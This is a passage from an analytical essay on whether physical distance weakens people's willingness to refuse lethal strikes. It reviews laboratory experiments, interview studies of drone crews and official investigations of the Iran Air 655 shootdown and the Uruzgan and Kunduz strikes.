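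Neither account gives the size of the effect. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026), a replication that Rutchick also worked on, does report it, and the result is weaker. Katz and colleagues randomly assigned students to sit two feet from the machine or two feet from a screen showing it in another room. They analysed data from 205 students, after excluding ten who had not believed the insects were dying.

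Beyond the two ladybugs every student had to kill, students in the room killed 4.37 on average and remote students killed 4.96. The difference was 0.18 of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.18) and was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with remote students killing anywhere from 0.3 fewer to 1.5 more ladybugs than students in the room. Reliably detecting a true effect of d = 0.18 would take nearly 1,000 students, so the replication neither confirms nor refutes the 2017 finding.

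Remoteness had a clearer effect on how students felt. On a nine-point scale of negative emotion, remote students averaged 5.06 and those in the room 5.91, an effect size of 0.42. Students who felt less bad also tended to kill more, and Katz and colleagues suggest that remoteness encourages killing by dulling the emotions that would restrain it. But they measured emotion only after the killing, and students who had killed many insects may have told themselves that it didn't bother them.

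A shooting game produced a similar split between feeling and action. In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* (2016), Petras, ten Oever and Jansma had 15 volunteers shoot virtual soldiers and spare virtual civilians, seen either from about two metres away or from above and further off. Brain recordings suggested that the volunteers were more aroused at close range. But their response times averaged 546 milliseconds close up and 552 from above, and their error rates did not differ significantly. The instructions told the volunteers whom to shoot, so they had little opportunity to show reluctance.

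The ladybug experiments also have an important limitation as evidence about a veto. Every student had to kill at least two insects, so the researchers measured how far people went once they had agreed to kill. Students who refused outright took no further part. In the replication, four of the 219 recruits withdrew after hearing about the task or seeing the machine, and the comparison excludes them.

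### Blurred faces

Moving a victim to another room changes many things at once. In *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023) changed only the image of a person's face. Participants in their Dictator Game divided $2 between themselves and a partner who had no say. Some participants saw the partner's photograph, and others saw it reduced to a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles. Even the grid has more detail than an image from a camera whose pixels each cover 10 centimetres of ground, in which a face would be about two pixels wide.

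In the first experiment, participants gave 14 cents less when the face was blurred. In the second, each participant saw both clear and blurred faces, and the gap grew to 29 cents, perhaps partly because the contrast made the study's purpose easier to guess. In the third experiment, participants first had a 30-second video call with the partner, and blurring only the face reduced the gift by 17 cents. Köbis and colleagues estimate that blurring increased selfishness by about 15 percent across the three experiments.

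The participants always knew that a real person would lose the money, so ignorance of the consequences can't explain the difference. A face carries some information, such as a person's age or mood, but none of it changed how the game worked. These are the cleanest experiments on visibility, and they support the idea that seeing someone affects how much weight people give that person's interests.

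But keeping an extra 14 cents is very different from killing, and the results of a second game were less consistent. In the Charity Game, participants divided the money between the partner and the World Food Programme. Blurring the partner's face made no difference in the first experiment, increased donations to the charity in the second and reduced them in the third. Köbis and colleagues have no convincing explanation. This game is closer to a decision about a strike than the Dictator Game, where keeping more money benefits only the participant. A commander usually weighs the people on the screen against other people whom the strike is supposed to protect.

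### What people say they would do

Researchers can study killing more easily by describing a strike and asking people what they would decide. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked 464 Americans whether a pilot should fire on a farmhouse containing an Islamic State chemical weapons maker and one other person. When the second person was an innocent farmer, 24.2 percent said the pilot should fire, compared with 77.9 percent when he was another Islamic State soldier. When the description said that nothing was known about him, 58.5 percent said the pilot should fire, although the law presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. The airman near Mosul had also seen someone he couldn't identify, and he called off the attack.

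Answers like these may be poor guides to behaviour. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018), Bostyn and two colleagues at Ghent University staged a version of the trolley problem that appeared real. Each of 192 students faced two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. In 20 seconds the five would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but most students were very uncomfortable and only 12 were certain that the threat was fake. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

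In the hypothetical version 34 percent declined to press the button, compared with 16 percent in the real one. The students' answers to ten other moral dilemmas helped to predict their responses to the hypothetical version but not their behavior in the real one. Measures of empathy and psychopathy did not predict that behavior either. The comparison is imperfect, because the hypothetical group answered immediately after the other dilemmas while the real group waited a week or two. Declining also left five mice to suffer, so it was not simply the merciful choice.

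Experts are no better at predicting what other people will do. Psychiatrists who read a description of Milgram's basic experiment underestimated the obedience rate by a factor of 500, according to Haslam and colleagues.

These results weaken Hildreth's most quoted remark, that he would have bombed the village from an F-105. He was answering a hypothetical question about himself, decades later. He knew far more about his own mind than a student knows about imaginary mice, but he had never faced that choice in a jet, so his actions in the Skyraider are much better evidence.

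### What each experiment varied

"Distance" covers several different changes in these experiments, and most of the comparisons altered more than one thing.

| Main change | Comparison | What may also have changed | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Ladybug machine supposedly nearby or in Virginia | Little, since both groups used a video link | No significant difference |
| Presence, replaced by live video | Ladybug machine in the room or on a screen, in Katz and colleagues | Image detail, sound, vibration | Slightly more killing when remote, compatible with no effect |
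| Presence, replaced by a wall | Dolinski and Grzyb's learner in the room or behind a wall | Sight, sound, and whether the learner could see the participant | Fewer refusals when the learner was behind a wall |
| Visibility | Partner's face clear or blurred, in Köbis and colleagues | Clues to age and mood | Smaller gifts to blurred partners |
| Touch | Milgram's learner in the same room, with or without contact | Physical effort | Less obedience with contact, but possibly by chance |
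| Responsibility | Milgram's volunteer working the switch or only reading questions | An obedient companion in the room | Much more obedience when someone else worked the switch |

Responsibility made the largest difference, and range the least. This fits poorly with the usual version of Grossman's theory, though his formula does include authority and shared guilt. It is also a reason to look closely at how a strike divides up the work, since an analyst who only confirms a vehicle's identity resembles the volunteer who only read the questions. Experiments with AI advice can test whether software that recommends a target has a similar effect.

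A drone crew is far from the people on the ground, but its aircraft is close to them. Nagel and Waldmann found that people feel a stronger duty to help when their means of helping is near the victims, even if they themselves are far away. The finding so far concerns only judgments about helping, but if it also holds for harm, the crew of an armed drone might feel more responsible than we would expect from their distance alone.

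### From students to crews

The direction of the effect probably carries over to military crews, but its size can't. The effect appears with shocks and money, and more weakly with insects, in both obedient and free choices, and nothing about military training obviously reverses it. But killing an insect, though irreversible, unlike giving a nonlethal shock, is much less distressing than torturing or killing a person, as *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* points out. The students also had no enemy and no comrades to protect.

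Even a moderate effect would matter if it carried over to crews. In the earlier invented example, willingness to object was 0.6 and the chance of stopping a wrongful strike was about 0.30. If distance reduced willingness by the same proportion as it reduced refusals in Dolinski and Grzyb's experiment, those figures would fall to 0.26 and about 0.13. No one has shown that distance reduces crews' willingness by a similar proportion.

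Experience could also change people's willingness to harm. *How killing begets more killing (of bugs)* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which students fed woodlice into a sham grinder in two 12-second rounds. Those who thought the killing was real put in an average of 4.6 in the first round and 5.4 in the second. Those who knew it was a simulation put in about 5.5 both times. Reluctance thus lowered the count by about one woodlouse in the first round and by almost none in the second. A crew on its fiftieth strike may have little reluctance left for distance to weaken. Unlike the students, though, drone crews can spend weeks watching the same family through a camera, and interviews with crews are a better guide to how that affects them.

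The most serious gap is that nearly all of these experiments measure a general reluctance to do harm, whereas a person with a veto must block some strikes and allow others. Danielson and colleagues varied whether the victim was a legitimate target, but kept the pilot's distance the same in every version of the story. Their respondents distinguished sharply between a farmer and a soldier when they knew which was in the farmhouse. However, support for firing was more than twice as high when they knew nothing about the bystander as when they knew he was a farmer.

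## Drone crews who watch their targets from far away

The crew of an American Predator or Reaper, both large armed surveillance drones, may sit in Nevada while their aircraft circles over Afghanistan. They are much further from the people they attack than the bomber crews over Tokyo were. Yet they can watch one man on camera for weeks as he eats, prays and plays with his children before being ordered to kill him. Some writers think the screen makes killing easy for these crews, while others think that long, close viewing leads them to see the target as a person again.

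### The dispute over the screen

In 2010 the Dutch researchers Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est described drone operators as "cubicle warriors" who aim at blips on a screen without being fully aware that the blips are people. They expected this to produce moral disengagement, in which a person's usual objections to doing harm stop having any effect. Operators who had grown up with video games might notice little difference between playing and killing. Campo, who opposes this view in *Distance in War*, takes it to imply that crews never question an order or hesitate. But the argument doesn't depend on that. If the screen led even one in ten would-be objectors to keep quiet, the problem would be serious, even though plenty of crews would still hesitate, argue and lose sleep.

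In *Drones, information technology, and distance* (2013), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh explains that Aristotle held people responsible for an act only if nobody forced them to do it and they knew what they were doing. A man fighting hand to hand sees his opponent's face and feels him breathe, so he knows that he is hurting someone as vulnerable as himself. A remote attacker lacks much of this knowledge, and therefore the empathy that might hold him back. But drone crews spend most of their time on surveillance. Drawing on press interviews with pilots and their commanders, Coeckelbergh suggests that this lets them imagine the life of the person they are watching, which he calls "empathic bridging". He thinks it makes killing harder than the distance argument implies, but he doesn't think it generally stops operators from killing.

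Peter Lee, of the University of Portsmouth, had much better access to crews. He spent time with the two British Reaper squadrons and conducted 90 interviews in the Reaper community between 2016 and 2018. Lee argues in *The Distance Paradox* that crews have never been further from their targets, yet see them about as closely as a First World War pilot did. He compares the view from a Reaper camera at its highest magnification with that of the British pilot James McCudden, who shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards in January 1918. One Reaper pilot who had flown fast jets described learning exactly when a man ate and drove to the mosque, and later seeing the man's wife and children receive his body.

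In *Not so remote drone warfare*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) reached similar conclusions from interviews with French Reaper crews, who worked from an air base in Niger. He adds the idea of epistemic distance, or how little an attacker knows about the target. A former fighter pilot told him that he felt more responsible flying a drone than a jet. Other people choose a jet pilot's target and assess the damage afterwards, whereas a drone crew may find a suspect, follow him, kill him and count the dead. In the laboratory, responsibility mattered more than range, so this difference in responsibility could affect crews more than the quality of the picture does.

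The French also put four people in the cockpit: the pilot, the sensor operator, an intelligence coordinator and an image interpreter. In the American system, people in these roles may be in three different places. The French wing's commander said that if one crew member treated the mission too much like a game, another would remind him, "wait, these are women and children". A crewmate could catch a misreading of the video, but not something the camera missed. Jeangène Vilmer's 2020 quotations come from a handful of serving members of one wing, so they are better evidence of how the French want a crew to work than of how often anyone objects.

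### Campo's interviews

The most detailed evidence on refusals comes from Joseph Campo, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who had flown F-16s, Predators and Reapers. Around 2014 he interviewed 113 Predator and Reaper crew members in thirteen squadrons, then excluded two who were sure they had never killed anyone. The remaining 111 were 60 pilots and 51 sensor operators, about 4 percent of the Air Force's Predator and Reaper crews. He talked to each one privately, for fifty minutes on average, and took notes by hand.

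Only three people denied having had symptoms such as shaking hands or a racing heart before their first strike. Afterwards, 82 of the 111 (74 percent) had a marked emotional response. Sixty-three reported positive emotions and 36 reported negative ones. Some reported both, often pride in the mission and sadness at having killed. Ten had negative emotions that lasted more than two days.

Campo also reports that 94 percent had some psychological response to their first kill. That figure is a poor measure of reluctance, because he counted becoming more confident and seeking further missions as psychological responses.

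The crews' feelings depended heavily on what happened during a strike. Campo writes that negative emotions were 7.2 times "more likely" after a strike that caused or nearly caused unintended casualties than after a first strike. This must be a ratio of odds, since the rate for first strikes was 32 percent and 7.2 times that would be more than 100 percent. The percentages below, except the one for first strikes, are converted from his ratios.

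| Type of strike | Odds of negative emotions, relative to a first strike | Approximate share reporting negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| First strike | 1 | 32% |
| Friendly troops in danger | 3.0 | 59% |
| Actual or near collateral damage | 4.1 | 66% |
| Actual or near unintended casualties | 7.2 | 78% |

Crews evidently cared about bystanders, but they also cared about the soldiers they were supporting. Missions with friendly troops in danger had the highest overall rate of emotional response in the study. The technology that brings a crew closer to a target's family also lets them hear frightened soldiers asking for help, and their attachment to those soldiers can make them more willing to fire. Ross, one of Lee's British interviewees, found it hardest when a strike did not happen, perhaps because civilians were nearby, and he had to leave someone dangerous alive.

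All 111 respondents rejected the idea that flying a drone was like playing a video game, but Campo's wording encouraged that answer. He asked how they knew that what they saw was not a game. Two of the replies he quotes say that gathering intelligence could feel like a game, but that the feeling disappeared once crews expected a strike. If this feeling is common, it is worrying, because crews help identify people while gathering intelligence.

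### Doubting a strike and avoiding killing

Twenty-two crew members told Campo about a time they were directed to strike but something "did not feel right" about the situation, the target's identity or the surroundings. They held off, tried to work out for themselves what was happening, and then recommended or demanded something other than an immediate attack. All 22 firmly believed that striking as directed would almost certainly have caused unintended deaths.

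These are human vetoes, and people thousands of miles from the target used them. The 22 who objected were over a third of the crew members Campo asked, so he asked fewer than 66. That proportion doesn't measure the share of wrongful strikes that crews objected to, because someone who objected once in fifty strikes counts the same as someone who objected once in two. The interviewees had flown drones for 3.2 years on average, but Campo withheld the number of strikes for security reasons. He also combined delays with outright refusals, and he had only the crews' word that civilians would have died.

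Four of the 111, about 4 percent, had opted out of a mission because they were uncomfortable with killing. Two told their leaders, while the other two quietly manipulated the flying schedule. They could have hidden their reason fairly easily, since 37.5 percent of interviewees had opted out of a flight or strike mission for some reason, most commonly fatigue. Four more disliked killing but carried on out of duty or loyalty to the squadron. A psychologist at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada told Campo that, over four years, at least ten crew members had been removed from flying because of an aversion to killing.

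Lee met two British crew members who could no longer kill even a correctly identified enemy fighter in an authorised, lawful strike. One of them, Jake, had faced a choice between two men. He could lawfully attack either one but could not hit both with the same weapon. He asked himself what right he had to decide which of them would live another sixty years.

Opting out protects the crew member's conscience but may do nothing for the person on the ground. Changing shifts does not cancel the strike, and the replacement may be less reluctant. One of Campo's interviewees said, "If I don't do it [shoot], somebody else will have to." The 22 could help because they were willing to kill in general, and so were still on the crew when a particular strike looked wrong.

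The four who opted out contradict Dave Grossman, who wrote that he had found no one refusing to kill at what he called "maximum range". But they don't rule out an effect of distance, because Campo had no comparable interviews with infantrymen or jet crews. He acknowledges in *Distance in War* that remoteness may have weakened drone crews' reactions compared with other combatants'.

Both counts depend on what people were willing to tell Campo, an Air Force officer who was openly sceptical of the video-game comparison. The interviews were anonymous, which probably made embarrassing admissions easier. Still, people had more reason to tell the 22 stories, which flatter them, than to admit secretly dodging a mission. Self-reporting may therefore have inflated the count of vetoes and reduced the count of opt-outs.

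The requirement that every interviewee had already killed is a more basic problem. It excluded any sensor operator who refused the first strike and then transferred. Campo also had no access to people who had left flying after severe trauma. The interviews therefore cannot show how many others had refused.

### Sharper pictures and longer watching

Campo found no sign that a sharper picture or watching the target for longer made a strike harder on the crew, as both should if close viewing restores empathy. Several crew members had killed using high-definition video and noticed more gore, but none reported a change in their response. Others had tracked a target for more than a day before striking. All of them denied forming a personal connection, and none recalled a particular reaction to killing someone they had followed for a long time.

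The unanimous denials that Campo heard are hard to reconcile with Lee's account and with Huntington and Eckert (2022), who argue in *‘We watched his whole life unfold. . .Then you watch the death’* that prolonged observation offsets the dehumanising effect of distance. They open with a crew member who had watched a man play with his children before killing him, and who felt "remote but also very much connected".

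His evidence for these two results is thin, however. Each rests on "several" people, and he doesn't say how many. The video improved only from 480 lines to 720. At the same magnification, a person five pixels wide would become seven or eight pixels wide, a much smaller change than from invisible to visible. Crew members may also keep some distance on purpose. One told Campo that he wanted to feel disconnected because it helped prevent remorse, and a French image operator told Jeangène Vilmer that crews zoom out when a sight is too difficult.

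More importantly, Campo asked about targets that the crews had struck. Anyone who stepped aside because they had watched a family for weeks would have had no strike to describe. His results are therefore some evidence of how crews feel after killing a familiar target, but very little evidence of whether familiarity makes them more likely to refuse.

Watching a target for a long time could help a crew use its veto better even if it created no sympathy. A crew that knows a man's children and routine is more likely to notice when the children get into his truck. The watching could also make the crew more certain that he is a legitimate target if, for instance, they see him plant a bomb.

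### Distress after a strike

Drone crews' mental health has become part of this argument because their suffering seems to show that killing was not easy. Huntington and Eckert point out that drone operators have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) at the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft. Lee and others also discuss moral injury. The term has no agreed definition, but it describes the lasting psychological, social or spiritual harm that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

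Jamie, a British mission intelligence coordinator, joined the Reaper force after serving on the ground in Afghanistan because he wanted to make a positive difference. His first strike, on a Taliban vehicle carrying explosives, killed several civilians. He and the crew watched the area for hours afterwards and saw people remove the bodies. He was clearly not indifferent to the civilians, but his distress did not prevent their deaths.

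A veto depends on what a person does before the weapon hits, and distress afterwards is poor evidence of that, as it was for Venable's bomber crews. A drone crew member who refuses a doubtful strike may have little to regret, while one who goes along with it may suffer for a long time, so distress could be greatest among those who showed the least restraint. Equal rates of PTSD among drone and jet crews are also consistent with both groups being equally reluctant to strike, or with neither feeling any reluctance until they see the results.

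Some of the crews' distress comes from things other than killing. Eighteen hours after returning from a school trip with children, Simmo, a British sensor operator, was watching a man behead a prisoner and could not stop it. In 2011, an Air Force study found emotional exhaustion in 14 to 26 percent of American drone crews, caused mainly by long hours and rotating shifts. Physical arousal isn't a reliable sign of reluctance. Lee sat behind a sensor operator who held his breath through a missile's half-minute flight as he guided it onto its target, then exclaimed that his heart was beating out of his chest.

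Distress over one strike might make crews more restrained in the next. A crew member who has watched a family bury a father could look harder for children before another strike, or could ask for a different job. To test this, researchers would need to record how crews feel after each strike and count their objections to later ones. Interviews about a whole career can't reliably establish the order of these events.

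### What British strike counts leave open

Counting strikes seems to avoid the problems of memory and self-flattery. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020) gives figures that the campaign group Drone Wars UK compiled for British operations in Iraq and Syria from October 2014 to December 2018. Reapers flew 2,423 missions and carried out 398 strikes. Crewed jets flew 2,979 missions and carried out strikes on 1,238 of them, or 41.6 percent.

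The Reaper figure is the number of strikes, while the jet figure is the number of missions with at least one strike. A single British Reaper made three attacks on one day in December 2017. The 398 Reaper strikes therefore took place on at most 398 missions, or 16.4 percent of all Reaper missions. On these numbers, a jet was at least two and a half times as likely as a Reaper to attack on a given mission.

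The two aircraft did different work, so the comparison does not show that Reaper crews were more restrained. Reapers spend much of their time on surveillance, when a crew may have no strike to refuse. They also find targets for other aircraft or mark them with a laser. The Reaper that made three attacks in December 2017 supported seven more by coalition jets, none of which would count as a Reaper strike.

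The rate at which drone crews release weapons can depend heavily on the campaign. Before 2014, US Air Force Predators and Reapers released fewer than 4 weapons per 100 missions. From 2014 to the end of 2016, as the war against Islamic State got under way, they released about 17. The crews probably had many more targets and were ordered to attack them much more often. It is very unlikely that their reluctance to fire had fallen by three-quarters.

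A useful comparison would count how many times crews were directed to strike, how often they objected, and why. Lee comes somewhat closer to this, estimating that a British pilot might fire only once for every five or six times that he or she starts seeking authorisation or is called in for a possible strike. But the other four or five attempts could end because a commander says no, civilians appear or the target goes indoors, and Lee does not say how many ended because the crew objected.

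### Pilots of small video-guided drones

Reaper crews are unusual in working far from the battlefield. Jeangène Vilmer points out that most drones in armed conflict are much smaller and have such a short radio range that their crews must be on or near the battlefield. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides fly large numbers of first-person-view drones, small aircraft that carry an explosive charge and a camera. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's view and steers the drone into the target, usually from a few kilometres away.

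These pilots can see a person very close up on screen, but only for a moment. Suppose a drone approaches at 20 metres per second with a wide-angle camera that has 640 pixels across a 120-degree view. A person half a metre wide becomes five pixels wide at a distance of about 30 metres, a second and a half before impact. With three times as many pixels across the same view, the person would reach that width between four and five seconds before impact. Another drone with a better camera often finds the target first, so the pilot may know more than their own camera shows, though partly from someone else's description.

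The pilot of an explosive drone with a working video link can turn it away until almost the last instant, so the pilot's veto lasts longer than it would with a missile that flies to fixed coordinates. But the battery lasts only minutes and landing with a live charge is dangerous, so sparing someone will often mean wasting the drone or quickly finding another target. The pilots are also in danger, and the person on the screen may be about to attack their friends. Interviews with crews who watched one man for weeks from the safety of Nevada or Lincolnshire are therefore a poor guide to how these pilots will behave.

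Small drones can also fly low enough for the people below to see them and respond, whereas someone watched by a Reaper several miles up usually doesn't know it is there. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut gestured to a Ukrainian drone that he wanted to surrender. His gestures gave its crew a clear legal reason to hold fire. They stopped attacking him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines.

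## What screens and reports leave out

The crew near Bakhmut held fire because the man below could show them that he was surrendering. An operator usually has only a picture and other people's descriptions of it, so even someone willing to refuse a strike may see no reason to. In four disasters that official investigators examined, the decisive facts were sometimes missing from the screen. More often, somebody had seen them but misread them or did not pass them to the person who could stop the attack.

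### Pixels on a person

Suppose a drone camera is 6 kilometres from a road, with a view 1 degree wide and a picture 1,280 pixels across. The strip of ground in the picture is

2 × 6,000 m × tan(0.5°) ≈ 105 m

wide. Each pixel covers about 8.2 centimetres, so a person half a metre wide fills about six pixels, and a small child 30 centimetres wide fills fewer than four. A rifle might be eleven pixels long but less than one pixel thick, so it easily blends into whatever is behind it.

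If the operator zooms out to 10 degrees, the picture covers about 1,050 metres and the same adult fills six-tenths of a pixel. An infrared camera may still show a warm body as a faint dot with no shape.

The wide view covers a hundred times as much ground as the narrow one. In the narrow view, the edge of the picture is only 52 metres from a target at its centre. A child cycling towards the target at 5 metres per second covers 125 metres during a missile's 25-second flight, so a child who will reach the target when the missile does is outside the narrow view at launch. The wide view would include the child, but too small to make out. A camera with the coverage of the wide view and the detail of the narrow one would need a picture about 12,800 pixels across, and someone would have to search all of it.

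Engineers distinguish between detecting an object, recognising what kind of thing it is and identifying it more exactly. According to a 1950s rule of thumb from the US Army scientist John Johnson, an observer has an even chance of detecting an object about 2 pixels across its narrow side, recognising it at 8 pixels and identifying it at 13. Six pixels are therefore plenty to detect a person but slightly too few to reliably recognise the object as one. Movement helps because people walk in a distinctive way.

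Soldiers use "positive identification" to mean reasonable certainty that a target is lawful. Whether it is lawful depends on what people are doing and why, which even a high-resolution image may not show.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

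Nobody on the Vincennes saw the plane. The crew worked in a windowless room and relied on radar, which could not tell an Airbus from a fighter by its size, and on coded replies from the aircraft's transponder. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's memories. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian air route and sending a code that airliners use, although military aircraft can use it too.

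The crew believed an F-14 fighter was diving at them. The error began when the supervisor in charge of identifying aircraft picked up a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor had left the equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Another operator then labelled the airliner "F-14" on one of the senior officers' large screens.

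One officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and told Captain Rogers that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, and fired between two and three minutes later. On USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the aircraft was a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. They said they had told the officer in charge, who did not remember being told.

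In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer called out that the aircraft was losing altitude, although the operator's own console showed it climbing. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the report on without checking the console in front of him, explaining later that he "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The large screens could not show live altitude, and Rogers did not usually consult his own readout. The officers trusted their colleagues over correct instrument data, which is the reverse of automation bias.

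A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously reject or distort evidence that conflicts with what they expect. Fogarty also raised the simpler possibility that the petty officer may have read out the distance, which really was falling, and others took it for the altitude. Even then, people's expectations could explain why nobody caught the mistake.

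Rogers was not eager to fire and had turned down his adviser's request to attack at 20 miles. He had only about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the threat and deciding. The aircraft had not answered repeated warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening on the emergency frequency. General George Crist, who endorsed the report, thought being told falsely that the aircraft was diving may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, doubted that altitude alone would have settled the matter, since a climbing aircraft could also attack.

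Crowe has a point about altitude, but the air route and the civilian code also suggested an airliner, as did a timetable in the room that listed a flight due out 27 minutes earlier. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data.

### The vehicles at Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops were preparing to search the village of Khod in Uruzgan, southern Afghanistan, while a Predator crew in Nevada followed vehicles a few kilometres to the north. There were eventually three vehicles, carrying students, shopkeepers, families and men looking for work. Later that morning, after observers had watched for more than three hours, American helicopters attacked the vehicles and killed up to 23 people.

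The Predator's video also went to headquarters in Afghanistan and to analysts known as screeners at Hurlburt Field in Florida. The chief screener was a civilian contractor, according to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*. The screeners typed messages to the Predator crew, and the crew's pilot spoke by radio to an air controller who was with the ground force commander at Khod. The geographer Derek Gregory used the investigators' file to trace what happened to the screeners' messages in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations.

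At 5:36 the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The sensor operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners had not said "possible child" and told the controller there were two "possible children".

About two hours later, the controller asked whether this meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about 12 years old without asking the screeners, and the pilot radioed "early teens". The screeners then agreed and reduced the number to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The crew began weakening the report, but the screeners eventually went along with it.

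This rewording could leave even a commander who reasoned perfectly without grounds to refuse a strike. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that he thinks the odds are nine to one that the vehicles carry fighters. If a clear sighting of small children is ten times as likely with families as with fighters, it should reduce those odds to 0.9 to one, or slightly less than even. If a report of "early teens" is only twice as likely with families, the odds fall to 4.5 to one, and he is still 82 percent sure that the vehicles carry fighters.

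The screeners also doubted that the vehicles were a threat to Khod. One wrote at about 7:10 that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be circling round to attack. The Predator crew never passed this on. The pilot later defended assuming an attack as the "most conservative call" because it protected the American troops. By the time of the strike, the vehicles had moved from about 5.5 kilometres away to about 15.

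An objection did succeed at the special forces headquarters in Kandahar. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer who arrived shortly after 8:00, told the commander there that he had seen no hostile act or intent. He also reasoned that, because the video was poor, anyone the screeners could recognise as a child must be fairly young. The headquarters decided to have other helicopters stop the vehicles and search them.

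But nobody there told the ground commander at Khod, who had the authority to attack and was preparing to do so. His satellite radio was probably off to save its batteries. To reach him, the headquarters would have had to type a message to the Predator crew in Nevada. The crew would then have radioed the controller, who would have asked the commander to switch on a satellite phone. The ground commander said he had reported his plan between 8:20 and 8:30, but the transcripts investigators received stopped at 6:50. The duty officer at Kandahar insisted he would have stopped the strike if he had known about it.

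Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* recounts that the helicopter crews stopped firing after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, a strong sign that women were present. The screeners had reported 21 men and no women.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, mainly blamed the Predator crew. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) summarised his view that the crew had led the ground commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. Gregory reports in *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, that one investigator counted 19 passages in which the crew seemed predisposed to confirm the target. The crew's squadron commander replied that the air controller had wanted a strike first.

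Both criticisms are fair. The pilot did tell the controller that children might be present, and the controller replied by repeating that the commander wanted to "take out the whole lot of them" when more aircraft arrived.

The crew also spent much of the morning looking for weapons, whose presence could make an attack lawful. The sensor operator thought that if the people in the vehicles fired first, any civilian deaths would be the enemy's responsibility. In *Compliance Trap*, Holder (2022) uses the case to challenge the belief that reducing breaches of the law is the key to protecting civilians. The challenge is strong here because people searching for a legal basis to attack are not necessarily trying to find out who is in the vehicles.

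### The hospital at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles its target and fires cannon from its side, watched a hospital in Kunduz for 68 minutes. They then fired 211 rounds at it in half an hour. *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres / Doctors* (Hickman, 2015) reported 30 dead and 37 wounded. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, later raised the death toll to 42.

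The crew had left 69 minutes early to help American troops under attack, so they missed their usual briefing. One of the aircraft's communications systems failed on the way. Over Kunduz, they took defensive measures against a threat from the ground, which made their sensors less accurate. The air controller with the ground troops sent the coordinates of the target, a government compound held by the Taliban, but the crew plotted them in the middle of a field. They looked for a building nearby and found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital.

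The crew asked whether the compound was the right place. The controller asked the American ground commander, who asked the Afghan troops, and 15 seconds later the controller confirmed that it was. Neither the controller nor the commander could see the compound. When the crew reported nine men walking around it, the controller replied that the Taliban controlled the compound and that the men were therefore hostile.

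The crew nearly discovered the error. The aircraft moved to a position where its sensors were more accurate, and someone entered the coordinates again. This time they led to another compound, about 400 metres from the hospital. When the navigator asked for a description, the controller described a walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital matched this well enough for the crew to go back to it. They fired at least 25 minutes later.

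One crew member still worried that the description was vague. The crew had seen nobody at the hospital do anything hostile, and they asked which rule allowed them to attack. The controller said self-defence of friendly forces. Finally, the crew asked whether the target was a T-shaped building. The controller, again relying on the Afghans' description, said yes and cleared them to fire.

These were reasonable questions, but the crew put them to people who could not see the building on the screen. Asking whether it was T-shaped could not distinguish it from any other T-shaped building in Kunduz. Sending the building's coordinates would have been much better, because anyone who had the intended target's coordinates could have seen that the two sets did not match. The crew did not send the coordinates to any headquarters until seconds before firing.

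The coordinates would also have matched an entry on the military's no-strike list, which had included the hospital since October 2014. The crew did not have ready access to that list in the air, according to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

*Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016) portrays a crew who doubted the target for more than an hour until their commander gave in. But Hickman, who had the cockpit video and audio, concluded that the description had convinced them. If he was right, asking for confirmation made things worse by making a crew with justified doubts wrongly certain.

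Hospital staff began calling American officials at about 2:19, eleven minutes after the first shot. Their message passed through several headquarters, and at first nobody knew who was attacking the hospital. The ground commander stopped the gunship at about 2:38, so nearly two-thirds of the half hour of firing came after the staff had alerted American officials.

### The white car in Kabul

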